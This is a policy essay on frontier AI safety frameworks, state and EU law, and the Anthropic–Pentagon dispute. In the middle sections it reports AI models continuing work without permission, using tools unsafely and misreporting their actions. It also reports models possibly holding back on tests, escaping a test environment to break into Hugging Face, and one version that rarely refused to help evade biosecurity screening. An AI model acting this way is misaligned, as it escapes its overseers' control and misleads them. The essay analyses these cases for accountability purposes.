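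These figures are invented. Nobody has good estimates of the real ones, so capability thresholds are easier to apply. But capability thresholds ignore safeguards, and in this example the same model is within the risk limit with good safeguards and ten times over it with poor ones. No experiment with volunteers could measure an improvement as small as 1 in 10,000, so companies describe their thresholds with words such as "significant" and "meaningful".

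*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the 2025 revision, points out that the framework's High threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100%. Among a million people with the right background, that could mean anywhere from 100 to a million potential weapon-makers.

Safeguards are easier to quantify because testers can try to break them thousands of times. As in the self-copying example, supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* rises to about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

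| Clean tests | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 1 in 1,000 limit from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The weakest assumption is that the tests are independent. If a company runs 100 prompts 30 times each, and the model responds the same way to every repeat of a prompt, the 3,000 tests count as only 100 and the bound is 3%. Bounds of this kind also don't cover attackers who search for a jailbreak and share it.

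### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk that already exists. The idea is sensible in principle, since there is little point in withholding a model for revealing something that any library has. But the existing risk includes the risk from other AI models, which keep improving.

Suppose a novice with only a search engine has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task, and every company agrees not to release a model that raises that chance by more than five percentage points. Company A releases a model that raises it to 6%. Company B measures against A's model and releases one that raises it to 10%. Company C measures against B's model and releases one that raises it to 14%. Each company has stayed within the limit by adding four points, but novices are now seven times as likely to succeed. If all three had measured against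 the search engine, B's and C's models would have exceeded the limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid this problem by tying the baseline to a particular year, so that competitors' progress cannot move it. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

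A company can still change what happens after a model crosses one of its thresholds. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, say so publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the industry norm. But if the norm falls, weaker safeguards would meet that last condition. Anthropic may also defend a decision to go ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the decision, and Anthropic must publish its analysis of competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation.

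Under these conditions, a company must make the argument openly, which is better than making it silently. But several companies can still use it at once, each citing the others.

### What outside assessments found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed public assessment. It scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. The paper gives a score, with quotations and reasons, for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

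Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying one another. Some of the more specific findings bear directly on red lines:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.
- Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers.
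- Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.
- Many used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development.

The scores have limits. SaferAI graded the companies against a model of good practice that it had helped to develop, and a lower score from a different rubric would measure something different. The assessors checked whether commitments existed on paper, so a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic's 34% also predates the February 2026 rewrite. Still, the low marks for risk tolerance are hard to dismiss, because readers can check them against the wording of the frameworks.

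The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks, with 33 indicators in six domains. In the summer 2025 edition, its expert panel gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Both assessments rank Anthropic first and find that it falls short by a similar amount.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, according to that model's September 2026 system card.

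The higher threshold is fairly specific for a company policy. A model crosses it by enabling a team to design, test, produce and spread a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

No one can test this directly, since it would mean trying to build the weapon. Evaluators have to rely on harmless substitutes, tests of separate parts of the task, and expert opinion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's finding but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because several generations of models may do each part tolerably well before one can combine them, and tests of the parts would give little warning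 of that change.

A model might also hold back during a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz raised this worry about OpenAI's November models, whose scores on some biology tests had fallen slightly. OpenAI had rated both models High but not Critical in biology. Mowshowitz doubted that they deserved the Critical rating but was not confident, partly because the larger one showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Evaluators cannot tell from a lower score alone whether a model is less capable or more careful.

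Anthropic had also revised the threshold in May 2026, six months before the decision, "to better track the threat model of concern". In 2025 the corresponding threshold was whether a model could substantially boost the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The revised threshold was whether it could stand in for a top specialist, which is easier to picture and arguably harder to achieve. Anthropic published the changes, and there is no sign that it made them to let a particular model through, but it wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and gave the verdict itself.

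If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the line, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to apply its existing protections to more kinds of use and share its analysis of the threat with policymakers, but not to withdraw the model. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole at this level, including security strong enough to keep out well-resourced attackers, but it has not promised to meet that standard on its own.

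### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI, by contrast, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that in tests the model sometimes continued projects without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately.

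Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in making models more persistent. The company wanted a model that keeps working when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra did this better than earlier models. But a model that persists in this way may also go beyond the limits of its instructions.

A company under competitive pressure made this costly decision, which is evidence against the view that companies never keep to limits they set themselves. The decision followed several incidents over the summer. In July two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another OpenAI model had reached a public chatbot during training that was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its strongest models while it added precautions.

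OpenAI's published thresholds had little effect on how it judged two of its models. GPT-6 Astra crossed the Critical threshold for hacking, the highest in the framework, and OpenAI still released it. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a "bar" for obedience and honesty that had no published cut-off. Outsiders learned roughly where this behaviour red line ran only when a model failed to meet it.

Outsiders also could not tell whether OpenAI held its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the same standard. OpenAI released it on 17 November and said it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have reported better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders could know only if OpenAI published the same measurement for both models, along with the pass mark.

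A day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called such cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

### Can companies judge their own case?

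The obvious objection to all these frameworks is that the company that profits from a release also decides whether it is safe. The company writes the threshold, chooses the tests and can revise either. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, though the developers still write them.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that nobody else could do the job, because only the company can run the model without its safeguards, see how it behaved in training and assemble enough specialists to interpret the results. They add that publishing every detail of a biology test could help an attacker. These arguments have considerable merit. An outside panel working only from published documents could not have found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra.

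Companies also sometimes rule against themselves. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 is the clearest example, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to act as well. A model that ignores instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and paying customers would soon have complained. With biological weapons, the harm would fall almost entirely on people who are not customers, so commercial pressure would work against such a ruling.

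The argument from access is also weaker than it was, because companies can give outsiders access to their models. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, including a version with no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused such requests without the filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public may never have been exposed, but the model's own refusals, one of two layers of protection, had been nearly absent.

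SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after it first got access and four days before the release. It could recommend changes, but OpenAI made the decision. In nuclear regulation, the operator writes the safety case because it knows the plant best, but a regulator with its own experts decides whether to accept it. A company's superior knowledge is a good reason to have it supply the evidence, but a poor reason to let it decide whether that evidence is sufficient.

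Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The company has also proposed common limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, and its chief scientist concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

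Anthropic's policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, it requires outside review of a risk report only when the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information. A finding about biological weapons, like the one on Mythos 5.2, needs no outside review unless the Trust asks for it.

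## Laws that hold companies to their published thresholds

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. The state requires each developer to publish its own limits but does not itself decide how dangerous a model may be. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a more demanding version in its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

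Legislators in both states first tried to set a red line themselves. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

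### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) places its heaviest duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Each of these companies must publish and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it manages the risks of models used only internally.

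The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

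The Act does not forbid a company to exceed this level of risk, though it looks like a threshold. The definition only determines which dangers the framework must address. A company could write that it will release any model whose risks its chief executive finds acceptable. It would probably comply with the Act if its framework covered the ten topics and the chief executive did make that finding.

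A company can also change its limits without anyone's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a literal reading, it could loosen a safeguard and release a model under the looser rule weeks before disclosing or explaining the change.

For each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The time limit starts at discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly may report an incident long after it happens without breaking the rule.

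Employees are the other source of information. SB 53 bars companies from punishing staff who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

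Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the leading ones. The Act does not specify how to count violations, which could matter more than the cap if a court counted each day or each release separately.

### New York and the European Union

A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that SB 53 and New York's bill were similar, and Hochul's amendments made them more so. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, whose safety and security chapter sets out what a signatory's framework must contain.

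| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million; some duties also bind smaller developers | Much the same group | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Framework | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
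| Whistleblowers | Own protections for safety staff | General state labour law | A promise not to retaliate, plus EU whistleblower law |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
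| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The EU code gives companies less freedom over what their frameworks contain. Every signatory must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. It must define in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The company still chooses the level, but its framework must require it to stop at some point.

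California's law makes more information public than the EU's, which relies more on disclosure to the regulator. Even in California, the public cannot use the state's public records law to obtain incident reports, whistleblower reports or the summaries of internal risks that companies send to the state, normally every three months. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must generally describe the kind of information removed and why. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual report on incidents until 2027, and that report will contain only anonymised totals.

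### Why Anthropic has two documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, this is the company's framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic thinks good practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

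Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy overlap only in part. The compliance framework covers the same four areas as the EU code, including hacking and manipulation. The voluntary policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and models that automate research. Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay development concern models able to automate AI research, so they are in the voluntary policy, which the company does not offer for enforcement.

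SB 53 gives companies a reason to put optional promises in a voluntary policy rather than in their legal framework. If a developer promises in its legal framework to pause whenever a biology test is inconclusive, the state can sue if it breaks that promise. Breaking the same promise in a voluntary policy risks mainly embarrassment. The Act offers no reward for promising more than the minimum, so a cautious lawyer would move every optional promise out of the framework and write the rest in terms such as "may" and "as appropriate". A company that promises only to "consider" a pause can comply without pausing. Such wording is already common in company frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues point out, limits what regulators can verify.

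There is no evidence that Anthropic divided its documents to escape penalties, and the arrangement has some merit. A company with a single, enforceable document might delete its most ambitious promises. A voluntary policy at least keeps them public, so employees and critics can refer to them.

SB 53 may also cover documents that a company does not label as its framework. It defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Attorney General could argue, with some support from the Act's wording, that both documents count. The Act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore be liable, but openly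 withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would not be a false statement.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation of a breach within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

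GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. The Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in Model Republic, presents the case as part of a pattern in which companies fail to keep commitments that would delay a release.

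OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Citing the safety report it had published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

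The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new model lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI clarified the condition in the same document that announced GPT-5.3-Codex, when only one reading allowed the release to go ahead unchanged. It may always have intended that reading, since a model that can hack but cannot act alone for long is less likely to cause harm on its own. But OpenAI accepted as sufficient evidence that proxy tests had not shown autonomy, which is weak by the "cannot rule out" standard it adopted six months later for Astra.

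The ambiguity would help OpenAI with only part of a case under SB 53. The Act excuses an inaccurate statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such excuse for failing to comply with the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

No court has had the chance to rule on this. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models that the company was using internally at large scale.

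### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than published material and heavily limited disclosures, and says the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that this figure is OpenAI's own count of the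 times it lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

SB 53 was written to address companies that ignore their own policies, but the suit's two claims rest on older, more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes.

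The older laws offer stronger remedies. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework faces only a fine, of at most $1 million per violation. In this suit, the state is asking for court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 200 violations would total $1 million.

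The Hugging Face attack may not have been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Three of the Act's four definitions require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

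OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

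### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Supporters want it for AI because a company would otherwise have to follow as many as 50 sets of rules. Opponents object that Congress has not passed a comparable safety law, so removing the state laws would leave little in their place. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom used this argument to defend SB 53 when he signed it.

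In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking such laws and directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and in early December 2026 there was no sign that any of these had overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

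States have continued to act in the meantime. Newsom signed two more AI safety bills in 2026, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta says he opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. He also joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI models, so the dispute is partly about whether a federal law would add to state rules or replace them.

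SB 53 already defers to federal authority in several ways. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a Pentagon contract could override a company's duty to follow its published framework.

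## Anthropic's two contract limits and the Pentagon

A supplier can also write red lines into a contract, as Anthropic did when it provided its Claude models to the US military, which has used them since 2024. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds.

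### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The limits caused little trouble at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic already let the military do things it forbade ordinary customers to do, including some offensive hacking.

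As red lines, the two limits were little more than stated prohibitions. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it would have learned of a violation by the Pentagon only if someone told it. It also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Claude Gov.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

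Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Claude as both too risky to use and essential to national defence.

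Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

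### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI said it also had three red lines: its technology could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two sound almost identical to Anthropic's, but the limits in the contract extracts OpenAI published are narrower than the company's summary. The extracts begin by allowing the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, and the limits come after that.

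The weapons clause in the extracts bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. That helps if a court would read the contract the same way, but the limit would still be the one the Pentagon's rules had set at signing.

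On surveillance, the first version ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, in line with existing legal authorities. Critics pointed out that a programme with any constraint might be allowed. Within days OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. This is a real improvement, because the purchase of such data is one of the main gaps in US privacy law. But the word "intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental.

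| | OpenAI's stated limit | The published contract wording, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |

OpenAI also relied on practical controls. It would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, and a safeguard that a supplier can operate may be more effective than a clause it cannot monitor. Outsiders cannot check either one because the work is classified.

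Google followed in the spring with an agreement for classified work. According to press reports, the agreement permits any lawful government purpose. Under its terms, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If those reports are accurate, Google's limits are closer to a statement of intent than to a prohibition.

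### The case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, rather than a company nobody elected, should decide how the military uses AI. Americans elect a president and a Congress, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts and inspectors check that officials obey them. If a supplier may forbid a lawful use because it finds the law inadequate, military policy depends partly on the views of whoever runs the company at the time. Another supplier might refuse to let its software help defend a particular ally, and the same principle would support that refusal, even if people who like Anthropic's two limits might object to it.

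The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or condition critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Suppose that 40 drones are approaching a ship, and an officer approves a defensive system once and leaves it to engage each drone. Lawyers could argue for weeks about whether that is fully autonomous, but the crew has perhaps a minute to respond. A model trained to avoid autonomous killing might delay at the wrong moment, and nobody on the ship could override it.

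Michael supported this worry by saying that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably saw this as flexibility, but to a military planner it meant calling a software company during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object to that use.

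These are good reasons for the Pentagon to want a different supplier, but it is much less clear that they justify a blacklist. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could simply choose not to buy the model. The government replied that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of products that its contractors supply. This is a fair point about contractors' military work, but it does not explain why a company that makes aircraft parts should have to stop using Claude in its marketing department.

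### The case for keeping the limits

Anthropic defended the two limits on different grounds. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do. Much information about Americans is legal to buy or collect in small pieces, and for a long time the cost of combining the pieces protected people better than the law did. An analyst who works 2,000 hours a year and spends one hour on each person could cover 2,000 people a year, so covering 330 million Americans in a year would take 165,000 analysts. At ten cents a person, a model could do the same work for $33 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a surveillance programme can go from impossible to cheap without any change in the law, and a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would permit it.

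Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose a weapon's targets. A weapon that chose the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks would do so about 50 times in 50,000, and because every copy would run the same model, the errors might happen at the same time. Amodei presented this argument as based on knowledge of how the models fail, not as a judgement on how the military fights. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

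The reliability argument for the limit on weapons would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, so that limit is closer to a safety warning than to a red line. The argument for the limit on surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because more accurate models make surveillance more effective.

Anthropic wanted its warning to be binding. Aircraft makers also tell air forces what their products cannot safely do, and this is not considered a veto, but a pilot may exceed the maker's speed limit in an emergency. The Pentagon can reasonably say that it should decide how much unreliability to accept in war, as it does with every other weapon. Its argument is weaker on surveillance, where the people at risk are citizens who have not agreed to anything and would probably never find out, and where officials often interpret the law in secret.

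### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because they were made under different laws. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and concerns the military's national-security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology more broadly. Challenges under the second law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

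The two courts' interim rulings went opposite ways. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the § 3252 designation and the wider bans while her case continued. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case before them. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as comparing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's access to AI during a war. The United States was fighting Iran at the time. The full decisions came in August and September.

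| | Judge Rita Lin, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Law | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all wording | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets hostile, covert acts | No |
| Less intrusive measures | The Pentagon showed no sign of having considered any | The Pentagon could reasonably prefer a clean break |
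| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Anthropic should have had them first | Having them afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin also ruled on Trump's order to all agencies and on Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported the contractor ban.

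Her ruling depends heavily on how thin the evidence was. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Under the Pentagon's own regulations, the intelligence under secretary should have assessed the risk. Michael dated the memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and that the Pentagon tested each new one before using it. The government did not dispute this. It relied instead on the possibility of Anthropic poisoning a future version, and on a loss of "trust".

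Lin found this implausible, partly because the government then kept negotiating with Anthropic and discussed using the company's new Mythos model for sensitive work. She also thought the breadth of the sanctions revealed their purpose, since fear of sabotage in military systems was no reason to ban Claude from the housing finance agency. Her order allows the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

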